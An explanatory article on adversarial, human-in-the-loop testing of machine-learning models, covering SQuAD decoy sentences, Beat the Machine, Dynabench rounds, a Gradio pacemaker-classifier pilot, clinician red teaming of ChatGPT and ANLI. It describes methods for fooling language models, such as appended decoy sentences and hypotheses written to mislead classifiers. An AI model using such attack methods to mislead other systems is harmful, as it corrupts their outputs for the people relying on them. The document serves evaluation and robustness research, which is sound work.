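# Finding a model's failures during development: adversarial and human-in-the-loop testing

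## How people search for a model's failures while it is being built

Adversarial testing of a machine-learning model means trying to construct inputs that the model gets wrong. In the human-in-the-loop form, a person types an input, sees the model's output at once, and tries again with something harder. Developers do this before release, while they can still change the model, and they often add the failures to its training data. Some use Gradio, a tool that puts a model behind a simple web page so that people who do not program can query it. Others use Dynabench, a public platform where people try to fool models. In newer versions, a second model writes the adversarial inputs.

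It has been hard to determine whether retraining improves a model only on attacks like the ones it was trained on, or also on ordinary inputs. Researchers ran most of the controlled experiments between 2019 and 2022, on language models far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores measure only those older models.

### Why a high score can hide failures

Developers normally measure a model on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training. These usually come from the same source as the training data, with the same kind of text and the same instructions to the people who wrote the examples. Researchers call this an in-distribution test. It is a good check on whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but a weaker check on whether it can do the task, because any quirk in how the data was collected appears in both the training and test sets.

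A well-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, a worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The label is correct, but negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and so many workers used it that it became a good sign of the contradiction label, whatever the premise.

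Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named such accidental patterns annotation artifacts and measured their extent. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labeled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always guessing the most common label would score 34%. The best of three full NLI models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the items the classifier labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The overall score can therefore overstate a model's competence at inference.

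In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and marks the span of words in the passage that answers the question. The best-known dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), with over 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The paper scored models with two measures. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for words that overlap with a reference answer.

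Suppose a passage mentions that a library reopened in the spring of 1987 after repairs. The reference answer is "the spring of 1987", and the model marks "the spring of 1987 after repairs". Exact match (EM) is 0 because the answers differ. Without the article, the reference has three words and the model's answer has five, including all three from the reference. Precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, is 3/5. Recall, the share of the reference words that the model marked, is 3/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75. If there are several reference answers, the best match counts. EM penalizes harmless differences. On the SQuAD test, people reached 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, mostly because one person had included an inessential phrase that another left out.

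In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a paragraph that names John Elway as the quarterback who won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model correctly answered "John Elway". They then added a decoy sentence to the end of the paragraph, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, decoys like this cut the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4 when each question was scored on the worst of up to five decoys. With one decoy picked at random, the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely still lost between 30 and 34 points, while human readers lost 3.4.

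A score can mislead without any attack at all. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated SQuAD's procedure on new source texts. They split the gap between an old and a new test result into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L is the model's average error, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the sources they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning models against one test. The middle bracket is distribution shift, the effect of changing the source. The last bracket is random variation from sampling.

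Fresh questions on Wikipedia isolate the effect of tuning, which was small. Across more than 100 models, scores on the old and new Wikipedia tests differed by 1.5 F1 on average. Changing the source had a larger effect, with models losing 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers took the same tests and lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. Models that did better on the old test tended to do better on every new one, so the old scores were still useful for comparing models, even though they were a poor guide to how well any model would do on other sources.

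### Looking for errors on purpose

Inspecting more ordinary data is a slow way to find rare failures. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost; workshop paper 2011, journal version 2015) illustrates this with a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hateful and the classifier correctly labels about 95% of both hateful and other pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages would then contain about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier would miss about one of them. A reviewer would have to go through the whole sample to find that page, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms.

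The researchers paid people to find "unknown unknowns", errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, so its output gives no sign of a problem. Workers submitted addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong, and trusted reviewers decided whether it had. The bonus, at most 50 cents, grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong output. In the hate speech task, 27% of submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly across confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These gaps depend partly on the comparison sample. A sample of only low-confidence pages would contain more errors, but the developers could already suspect those. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence.

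The method differs from active learning, a family of techniques for reducing the number of labels a model needs. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes an algorithm that selects items from a pool of unlabelled data for a person to label. Attenberg and colleagues point out that many selection rules favour the items on which the model is least certain. That is a sensible way to refine a model, but it steers away from cases where the model is confident and wrong. People in active learning also label inputs that already exist, whereas an attacker supplies the input. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described machines as working in a "closed world" of the data at hand, while people can think of cases that are missing from it.

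Adversarial filtering, despite its name, also uses only existing data. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied AFLite, an algorithm that removes the easy items from a dataset. It splits the data at random many times, trains a simple classifier on one part of each split, and records how often these classifiers correctly label each item they weren't trained on. It then deletes the items labeled correctly most often and repeats the process on the rest. On SNLI this reduced 550,000 training examples to 182,000, and a strong model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. Training on the smaller set improved accuracy on some tests outside SNLI and lowered it by a few points on some others. The gains included a rise from 28.2% to 46.3% on items where the hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise without following from it.

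This procedure adds no new examples, so it can't fill gaps in the dataset. Deleting easy examples can also introduce new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a clue to the label.

A second source of the method was a computer security contest called Build It Break It Fix It. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for language systems, called Build It Break It. Builders supplied systems, most of which judged whether a film review was positive or negative. Breakers took a real sentence and changed it slightly to make a minimal pair, such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, so the breaker could identify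 the change responsible. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six sentiment systems. The language contest ended after scoring, without a Fix It stage.

### One round, step by step

Restoring the repair stage turns the contest into the loop that most later work shares. Developers put a model where people can query it, people attack it, others check the attacks, and the developers retrain the model and open the new version to attack. Each cycle is called a round. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the loop in general terms. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed example, with twenty rounds on natural language inference (NLI).

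Exposing the model lets attackers see its output within seconds. Attenberg and colleagues learned why this matters when workers using their first version waited minutes or hours for a verdict and could not tell whether they were doing well. But instant feedback requires a rule for what counts as an error. For a classifier, an error is a wrong label. For extractive question answering, developers can set an F1 threshold and count any answer below it as wrong. Free text such as a summary has no single correct version, so somebody has to judge it. The choice of model also matters, because people will find the weaknesses of the model they are testing and may miss those of its successor. Kiela and colleagues suggest exposing several models with different designs together.

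People then try to fool the model. Wallace and colleagues gave each worker a passage, asked for ten hypotheses about it, and paid a bonus for each one that fooled the model and passed checking. All the examples people write this way are called adversarial data, including those that don't fool the model. Standard data is the examples people write for the same task without a model to fool.

People who are paid per error will look for easy ones. In Beat the Machine, the developers wanted hateful pages that the classifier had missed, but workers sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easy to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The developers then split the task in two, one for each direction of error, so that they could reject irrelevant submissions quickly. Attackers who settle on a few tricks, or who write sentences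 that no ordinary user would produce, are harder to guard against, and they may leave the new data as skewed as the old.

Other people have to check an attacker's labels because the attacker, rather than the model, may be wrong. Breakers in Build It Break It supplied their own labels, but the organisers later found some of them questionable and recommended a separate validation phase. Wallace and colleagues had at least three other workers label each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. They kept the example if all three agreed, and otherwise brought in two more workers and required four votes out of five. About 37% of the hypotheses written against the regularly updated model failed this check, compared with 30% of those written with no model present. Automatic attacks need the same care. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that a significant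 portion of machine-made edits meant to preserve the correct label had changed it or left human raters disagreeing. A strict vote probably has a drawback, since it also discards inputs that people find difficult, and the model may be failing on some of those too.

An attack's success is usually measured by its fooling rate, the share of attempts on which the model errs and other people confirm the writer's label. If the model's output differs from the writer's label on 80 of 200 attempts, and the checkers agree with the writer on 60 of those 80, the apparent error rate is 80/200, or 40%, and the fooling rate is 60/200, or 30%. Kiela and colleagues call their version the validated model error rate (vMER) and define it as human-validated model errors divided by all examples.

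Teams use different denominators for the fooling rate. A team that first threw out 20 of the 200 attempts as spam would report 60/180, or 33%, for the same work. The fooling rate also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will meet an error, since most of them are not trying to cause one. It depends on the attackers and the interface as well as the model, and Kiela and colleagues caution that the figures are not necessarily comparable across tasks.

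To repair the model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Wallace and colleagues used all the checked examples collected so far, including those that had not fooled the model. Attenberg and colleagues warned that overloading the training data with a model's worst mistakes can be disastrous, much as a few outliers can pull a regression line away from the rest of the data.

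Repeating the cycle against each retrained model is called dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC). The hope is that old tricks stop working and attackers have to invent new ones. But a model can get worse at something that an earlier round had fixed, so Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on the data from every past round, along with any good fixed test. They also expect each round to cost more than the last, because a stronger model takes more attempts to fool. A falling fooling rate may reflect a better model or less inventive attackers. Wallace and colleagues saw the rate vary between rounds for a model they never changed, because different people were attacking it.

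### Testing the repaired model

A developer can test the retrained model on new examples from the source of its training data (an in-distribution test), on examples that people or programs wrote to fool some model (an adversarial test), or on examples from a different source that nobody wrote as an attack (an out-of-domain test). Jia and Liang showed how much the results can differ. They generated a decoy sentence for each SQuAD training example and trained BiDAF, a question-answering model, on the original and altered examples together. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the original data alone. They then changed the attack slightly, using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", and putting the decoy at the start of the paragraph instead of the end.

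| Test (scores in F1) | Trained on original data | Trained on original data and decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Decoys of the kind used in training | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Decoys with new fake answers, placed first | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. A tester who stopped after the second row would have thought the weakness was repaired. The lower two rows are both adversarial tests, so success on one attack did not carry over even to a closely related one.

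An adversarial test also depends on the model it was built to attack. In another experiment, Jia and Liang searched for ungrammatical strings of words that would confuse a particular model. Strings aimed at a single BiDAF model cut its F1 to 4.8, but an ensemble of BiDAF models still scored 46.4 on them. A new model can therefore do well on an old adversarial test partly because the test was built to attack a different model.

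Out-of-domain performance is also distinct from robustness to attack. Attackers focus on the weaknesses of one model that they think to look for. Moving from Wikipedia to product reviews changes vocabulary, style and subject together, without anyone choosing the changes to make the model fail. A model could handle that shift and still be fooled by a planted decoy, since few product reviews contain one. Conversely, Wang and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and they considered the link underexplored for language.

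Beat the Machine had already found some sign of the same separation on web pages. Attenberg and colleagues trained one classifier on the errors their workers had found by searching and another on errors from the sampled pages. Each classifier did fairly well on further errors from its own source but poorly on errors from the other.

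## Gradio: a cardiologist tests a pacemaker classifier

Paid online workers could attack the classifiers in Beat the Machine because most people can recognise a hateful web page, but few people can read an ultrasound scan of the heart. In medicine, the doctor who knows which inputs are unusual often can't program, while the person who can run the model knows little about the scans. *Gradio* (Abid, Abdalla and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that lets the doctor use the model directly.

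In a typical collaboration, they write, the expert supplies the data and comments on the project's overall progress but cannot try the model during development, and so has little basis for useful feedback. Nobody tests the model on the flawed or odd inputs that occur in practice but are missing from the training data, even though the expert often knows about them. Experts also tend to distrust a finished model they have never used.

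Abid and colleagues interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers who worked with specialists in other fields. Earlier teams had built visual tools for particular jobs, such as a dashboard for classifying heartbeats, but the interviewees thought these were too narrow for their own work. The interviews produced four requirements:

- The tool should handle text, images and audio, and work with at least three common programming frameworks (Scikit-Learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch).
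- Developers should be able to share a model by sending a link, ideally without repackaging the model or uploading it to a server.
- Experts should be able to alter an input, for instance by cropping an image, covering part of it or adding noise to a recording.
- The interface should run inside the notebooks where researchers write code, and inside ordinary websites, so that the public can try a model too.

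Altering inputs is the most useful of these for finding failures, because it lets an expert change one feature at a time, see which ones affect the output, and work out what extra data to collect. All 12 interviewees were developers, though, so the list reflects what they thought their collaborators needed.

### From a model to a web page

Gradio is a free Python library. In the 2019 version, a developer wrote a few lines of code specifying the input type, the output type, the kind of model and the model itself, and Gradio generated a web page. For an image classifier, the page had a box where a visitor could drop a picture, and a panel that displayed the predicted labels.

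The developer can also ask Gradio for a public link. The model keeps running on the developer's machine, which Gradio connects to the link through a secure SSH tunnel. When a collaborator submits an image, it travels through the tunnel to the model, and the output returns to the collaborator's browser. The developer doesn't have to rebuild the model's software elsewhere, and the collaborator needs only a computer or phone with a browser. The collaborator waits only for the model to run and for any network delay.

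A collaborator who sees a wrong output can press a flag button, which sends the input, the output and an optional message to the developer's computer. Flagging is quick, but no second person checks the flag, so its value depends on the collaborator's judgement.

### The pilot study

Abid and colleagues tested Gradio with a machine-learning researcher and a cardiologist who had already developed a classifier together. The classifier used a single frame from an ultrasound video of the heart to predict whether the patient had a pacemaker, and its AUC was 0.93.

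AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The classifier gives each image a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the output is "pacemaker". Lowering the threshold catches more pacemakers but causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of pacemakers caught against the share of other images wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random image with a pacemaker scores higher than a random image without one, so this classifier would put about 93 of 100 such pairs in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

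AUC is more informative than accuracy when one answer is rare. Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, used hospital data in which about 13% of patients had a pacemaker or defibrillator lead. On these data, a model that always answered "no" would be right about 87% of the time, but its AUC would be only 0.5.

But a high AUC doesn't show what the classifier is responding to. Patients with pacemakers may differ from other patients in age or heart shape, and a classifier could use those differences without detecting the device. This is a realistic worry because Ghorbani and colleagues also trained models to estimate age and sex from heart ultrasound images, with moderate success for age and better success for sex.

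Before the pilot, the cardiologist had sent the researcher new videos in monthly batches. The researcher trained the model on the growing dataset and reported figures such as accuracy and AUC, but the cardiologist had never used the model.

The researcher set up Gradio on the lab's server in about ten minutes and sent the cardiologist a link. The cardiologist uploaded an image with a clearly visible pacemaker, and the model detected it. He then painted over the pacemaker with a tool on the page and resubmitted the image. The prediction changed to "no pacemaker", and both collaborators sighed with relief.

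The two images differed only in the painted area, like the minimal pairs in Build It Break It. A classifier that relied on the patient's apparent age should have given the same answer to both. But a classifier that reacted to any patch of paint would also have passed this test, so it mattered that the cardiologist also covered other regions. He then tried harder images, and the model was generally right about those too.

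The model did much worse when the cardiologist flipped images from left to right, and its predictions often became wrong even though the pacemaker was still in the image. He flagged these images for the researcher. Abid and colleagues don't discuss whether the model would ever receive mirrored scans in a clinic. If it wouldn't, the failure might never affect a patient, but it suggests that what the model had learned about pacemakers depended on the scans' usual orientation.

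The cardiologist treated making the model fail as a challenge and spent much of the session altering a few images to do it, though nobody had told him to. When he flagged an image, he usually left the message blank. A researcher can easily recognise a mirrored scan, but for subtler failures the expert's explanation could be more useful than the image. He also asked for preloaded images and a saliency map. The map would highlight the regions that most influence a prediction, which would help him decide what to cover.

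### How much the pilot establishes

Abid and colleagues acknowledge that the study covered one pair of users for a short time. They don't report how many images the cardiologist tried or how many he flagged, so readers can't calculate a fooling rate. He became more confident in the model, but they had no quantitative measure of trust, and his confidence rested on a small number of images that he chose himself. Although the painting test is good evidence of what the model was using in those images, it is weak evidence of how often the model would be right on future patients.

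The people involved also had ties to Gradio. Five of the paper's six authors listed Gradio's company as an affiliation. The acknowledgments name the participants as Amirata Ghorbani and David Ouyang, who published their 2020 heart-ultrasound paper with two of the Gradio authors. Abid retold the story in the Practical AI podcast episode *Quick, beautiful web UIs for ML apps* and described himself as one of the people who had built the classifier. These ties don't make the observations wrong, but an outside team might have looked harder for cases where the tool did not help.

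The largest gap is that Abid and colleagues report no retraining or further testing after the researcher received the flagged images. In the 2020 paper, a partial sequel, Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the painting test on EchoNet, which detected pacemaker leads and similar devices with an AUC of 0.89. This AUC is lower than the earlier one, but that isn't a sign of decline, because the two papers don't describe a shared test. Ghorbani and colleagues varied the training images by rotating them up to 20 degrees and changing their brightness. They mention flipping as a standard technique but don't report a test on mirrored scans, so the weakness that the cardiologist found may or may not have persisted.

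The pilot is therefore evidence that giving an expert access to a model produces failure reports, but it doesn't show whether those reports lead to a better model. On Practical AI, Abid explained that flags now went into a simple table on the developer's computer, and that many people were asking how to retrain a model on the problems they had seen. The Gradio team was still thinking about how to fit the tool into that larger process of testing and retraining.

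### Gradio in 2025 and 2026

Gradio's developers kept working in medicine at first. *An online platform for interactive feedback in biomedical machine learning* (Abid, Abdalla and Abid, 2020) presented GradioHub, a site where clinicians could try models on data unlike the training set. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, later bought Gradio, and the tool became much more general.

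By 2025, Gradio's own description called it a way to build demonstrations, chatbots and other web applications. The public link still worked as it had in 2019, with the model running on the developer's computer. Hugging Face's *One-Shot Any Web App with Gradio's gr.HTML* (2026) describes applications that a language model can write in full, including a timer for office work. In August 2026, *Wire It, Run It, Deploy It* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) introduced a canvas where people connect several AI models by dragging and dropping. The following month, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the chip company Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

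People still use Gradio for testing. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) describes a chatbot with an extra tab where its developers scored answers out of 10 for accuracy, relevance and personalization and saved the scores in a file. Scoring answers this way is more systematic than occasionally flagging one, but the developers still did the judging themselves, which Gradio's inventors had wanted to change.

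### What experts find when somebody counts

A much larger exercise provides some of the numbers missing from the pilot. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to find bad answers to realistic medical requests. "Red teaming", a term from computer security, means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Six medically trained reviewers then re-examined the answers.

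The participants produced 376 prompts. Chang and colleagues collected one answer to each prompt from each of four versions of ChatGPT, the last of which came out after the event. Of the 1,504 answers, 20.1% were inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. In one, GPT-3.5 estimated a due date for a patient whose last period began on September 1. It correctly stated that the method was to add 280 days, but it added about 90 and gave November 30. Other failures were easier to miss without clinical experience. A psychiatrist asked what to say to a patient's assistant about an overdue prescription, and the model's script disclosed the patient's depression.

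GPT-3.5 gave inappropriate answers 25.8% of the time, and the newer versions did so between 16.5% and 20.4% of the time. But 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately got an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, a team that had kept only the prompts GPT-3.5 answered inappropriately would have discarded all 81. Chang and colleagues released the full set for testing later models, but did not retrain any model on it.

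This kind of testing has since spread through medical AI. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review from 2026, found red teaming in seven of the studies it covered. The results probably depend a lot on who does the testing. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) analysed screen recordings of 12 clinicians using a diagnostic tool. The nine senior clinicians probed the data to test the model's logic, as the cardiologist had, while the three junior ones relied more on the tool's ready-made summary. With only three juniors, this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that a developer can't assume every doctor who gets a link will look for errors.

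The interface can also help people find problems. In *ExCritique* (2026), people had ten minutes to look for problems in AI-written explanations. They identified an average of 2.44 potential issues with a tool that pointed them towards suspicious patterns and 1.69 with a simpler tool, although they looked at a similar number of examples with each. Some of these issues may not be real faults, so the difference in real faults could be smaller. More structured methods have people write tests for one ability at a time.

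### From failure reports to retraining

Developers who act on feedback often see complaints decline. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 comments on an AI agent inside a medical records system. The developers changed the agent as the comments came in, and error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December. These are shares of the comments, not of the agent's outputs. The agent may well have improved, but the share could also have fallen because satisfied users commented more often or frustrated ones gave up.

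*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) reports the controlled comparison that the Gradio pilot lacked, though with online workers instead of experts. The model detected whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses, with over 99% accuracy. Workers saw photographs the model had misclassified and wrote an explanation of each error. Ten AI practitioners then used a tool called Deblinder to search 163 of these explanations for patterns. Seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or missing frames, and four suspected that it failed when the eyes were covered.

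Many such reports don't prove that a model has a systematic fault. As Cabrera and colleagues point out, people describe only the errors, so a dozen complaints about clear frames are compatible with a model that handles most clear frames correctly. The stated reason may also be wrong. Perhaps the glasses in those photographs also sat low on the face, and that caused the errors. Deblinder therefore let practitioners run the model on more photographs of the suspected kind, or edit one feature and resubmit the image, as the cardiologist had done with his paint tool.

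For the retraining experiment, Cabrera and colleagues started with random subsets of the original training photographs and added either 673 web images aimed at the suspected weaknesses, 644 ordinary web images of people with and without glasses, or 600 more photographs from the original dataset. They scored each retrained model by F1, calculated over whole images instead of words. The targeted images worked best at almost every training set size. Ordinary web images also beat extra photographs from the original dataset, so part of the benefit probably came from variety alone. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew to tens of thousands of photographs.

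Cabrera and colleagues reported only overall scores on the test set, not separate scores for clear frames or covered faces. Their results therefore don't show how much the retraining fixed the weaknesses it targeted, or whether it helped with any other kind of photograph. The researchers also retrained the model only once, and nobody then looked for new failures in the retrained version.

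## Adversarial NLI: three rounds of fooling and retraining

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people try to fool a natural language inference (NLI) model, and try again each time the team retrained it. Over three rounds, online workers wrote about 169,000 examples, testing them against the model as they went. Researchers still test language models on the resulting dataset, ANLI.

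### From a passage to a test item

Each worker received a target label and a context, usually a passage of several sentences, which served as the premise of the inference. One context in round 3 was a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field, tussled with a player and kept running. Players escorted it off while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment, so the worker had to write a hypothesis that followed from the passage but the model would label wrongly. The worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field."

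The worker then saw the probability the model gave each label. The model answered "neutral", so the attempt had worked. If the model had answered correctly, the worker would have tried again with the same context and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. The worker also recorded a reason for the error. A crowd that chants a name must think it knows the name, but the word "believe" may have made the statement look uncertain to the model.

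Two other workers labeled the pair, and both chose entailment, which made it a verified error. When the first two verifiers disagreed, a third broke the tie. Verifiers could also overrule the writer, and Nie and colleagues discarded pairs that nobody agreed on. Writers earned a bonus for each verified error.

Only verified errors went into the development and test sets. The training set also includes attempts that the model labeled correctly, and nobody checked those labels. Some workers wrote only for the test set, to check whether a model had only learned the habits of the training set's writers.

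### The three rounds

In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT-Large, a language model that Google released in 2018. Nie and colleagues had trained it on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of speech and writing. For the other two rounds, they used RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

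| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | One BERT-Large model | Ensemble of RoBERTa-Large models | Ensemble of RoBERTa-Large models |
| Training data of that model | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER (a fact-checking dataset), round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides |
| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
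| Fooling rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per success | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per success | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The fooling rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but RoBERTa was already a stronger model than BERT, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of retraining. Rounds 2 and 3 are a better comparison because both used RoBERTa models. On Wikipedia contexts, the only source the two rounds share, the fooling rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% and the average number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. That is a modest improvement for a model trained on 45,000 more adversarial examples, and it assumes that the workers in round 3 were as skilled as those in round 2.

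### What retraining improved

Nie and colleagues then trained models on growing amounts of the data. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT: plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT: plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
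| BERT: plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa: plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

BERT scored zero because the round 1 test contains only examples that this particular model got wrong. RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6% on the same test, which is higher than BERT's score after it was also trained on round 1's examples.

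For BERT, rounds 2 and 3 are fairer tests, because workers wrote them against RoBERTa. Training on round 1's examples raised BERT's accuracy by 3.7 points on round 2 and 0.5 points on round 3, which left it no better than guessing. It improved substantially on those tests only after training on examples from the same round. However, the tests are biased against carry-over from earlier rounds. RoBERTa had already trained on round 1's examples when workers attacked it in round 2, so the round 2 test consists of attacks that succeeded despite that training. Round 2's examples helped more on the round 1 test, where they raised BERT's accuracy from 44.2% to 57.3%.

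Part of the improvement may also come from annotation artifacts. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done with a simpler classifier. When trained on all the datasets, this model scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the RoBERTa model that was also given the contexts. Nie and colleagues take the small gap as a sign of how difficult the tests are. But the hypothesis-only model scored 29.4% and 32.2% when trained only on SNLI and MNLI. It had therefore learned something useful about the hypotheses from ANLI's training examples, and the full model could have learned the same thing.

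Some workers wrote examples only for the test set. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored about the same on their examples (31.4%) as on the whole ANLI test (31.1%). After training on all the data, it scored 49.7% on their examples and 53.7% on the whole test. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it suggests that the model had learned some habits of the writers it trained on.

Adding the ANLI data to training changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI very little. Nie and colleagues report record results on both, including 92.9% on SNLI against a previous best of 91.6%. But RoBERTa reached 92.6% without any ANLI data, so most of that gain came from the model.

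A model probably has to be trained on a mix of old and new data to keep its old scores, as Nie and colleagues did. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a small model trained on SNLI and then on ANLI fell from 89.2% to 78.2% on SNLI. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) reports a similar trade-off. Adding round 1's examples raised a model's accuracy on that round from 21% to 44%, but lowered it from 90% to 82% on SNLI and from 86% to 77% on MNLI.

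### Replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones

More training data often helps regardless of its kind, so Nie and colleagues also compared two RoBERTa models trained on the same number of examples. They trained one on all of the SNLI and MNLI training data, about 943,000 examples. For the other, they replaced about 163,000 of those examples with ANLI's entire training set.

On the ANLI development sets, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% in round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% in round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% in round 3. SNLI and MNLI scores changed by at most 0.1 points. In a second comparison, where ANLI made up half of a smaller training set, they changed by up to half a point in either direction. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data, even for SNLI and MNLI, but the results on those two tests support only the weaker conclusion that replacing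 ordinary data with adversarial data did no harm.

The comparison rules out the amount of data as the cause of the gains on ANLI, but it can't isolate the effect of having a model to fool, because ANLI also has different writers, instructions, pay and source texts. Nearly all of its contexts are longer than 20 words, compared with 14% in SNLI and 37% in MNLI, so some of the benefit may come from practice with longer passages. Subject matter may contribute too. Adding FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 from 47.6% to 54.0% without any examples from ANLI, although it didn't help on the later rounds. A cleaner experiment would collect new examples from the same contexts with and without a model in the loop, which is closer to what Wallace and colleagues later did. Matching the number of examples also doesn't match the work involved, since adversarial examples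 take several tries and need checking.

The clearest sign of improvement outside ANLI comes from a set of "stress tests" that other researchers had built with simple rules to probe particular weaknesses. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. Scores for negation, misspellings, long inputs and sentences with many shared words changed by less than a point. Nie and colleagues had tuned every model on sample items from each stress test, so the models had some familiarity with the tasks. But the models trained with and without ANLI both had this advantage, so it is unlikely to explain the large gain in numerical reasoning.

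### The reasoning that fooled the models

Numbers were also one of the workers' main ways of fooling the models. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of reasoning a person would need to label them. A second expert tagged 200 of the same examples, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the broadest categories.

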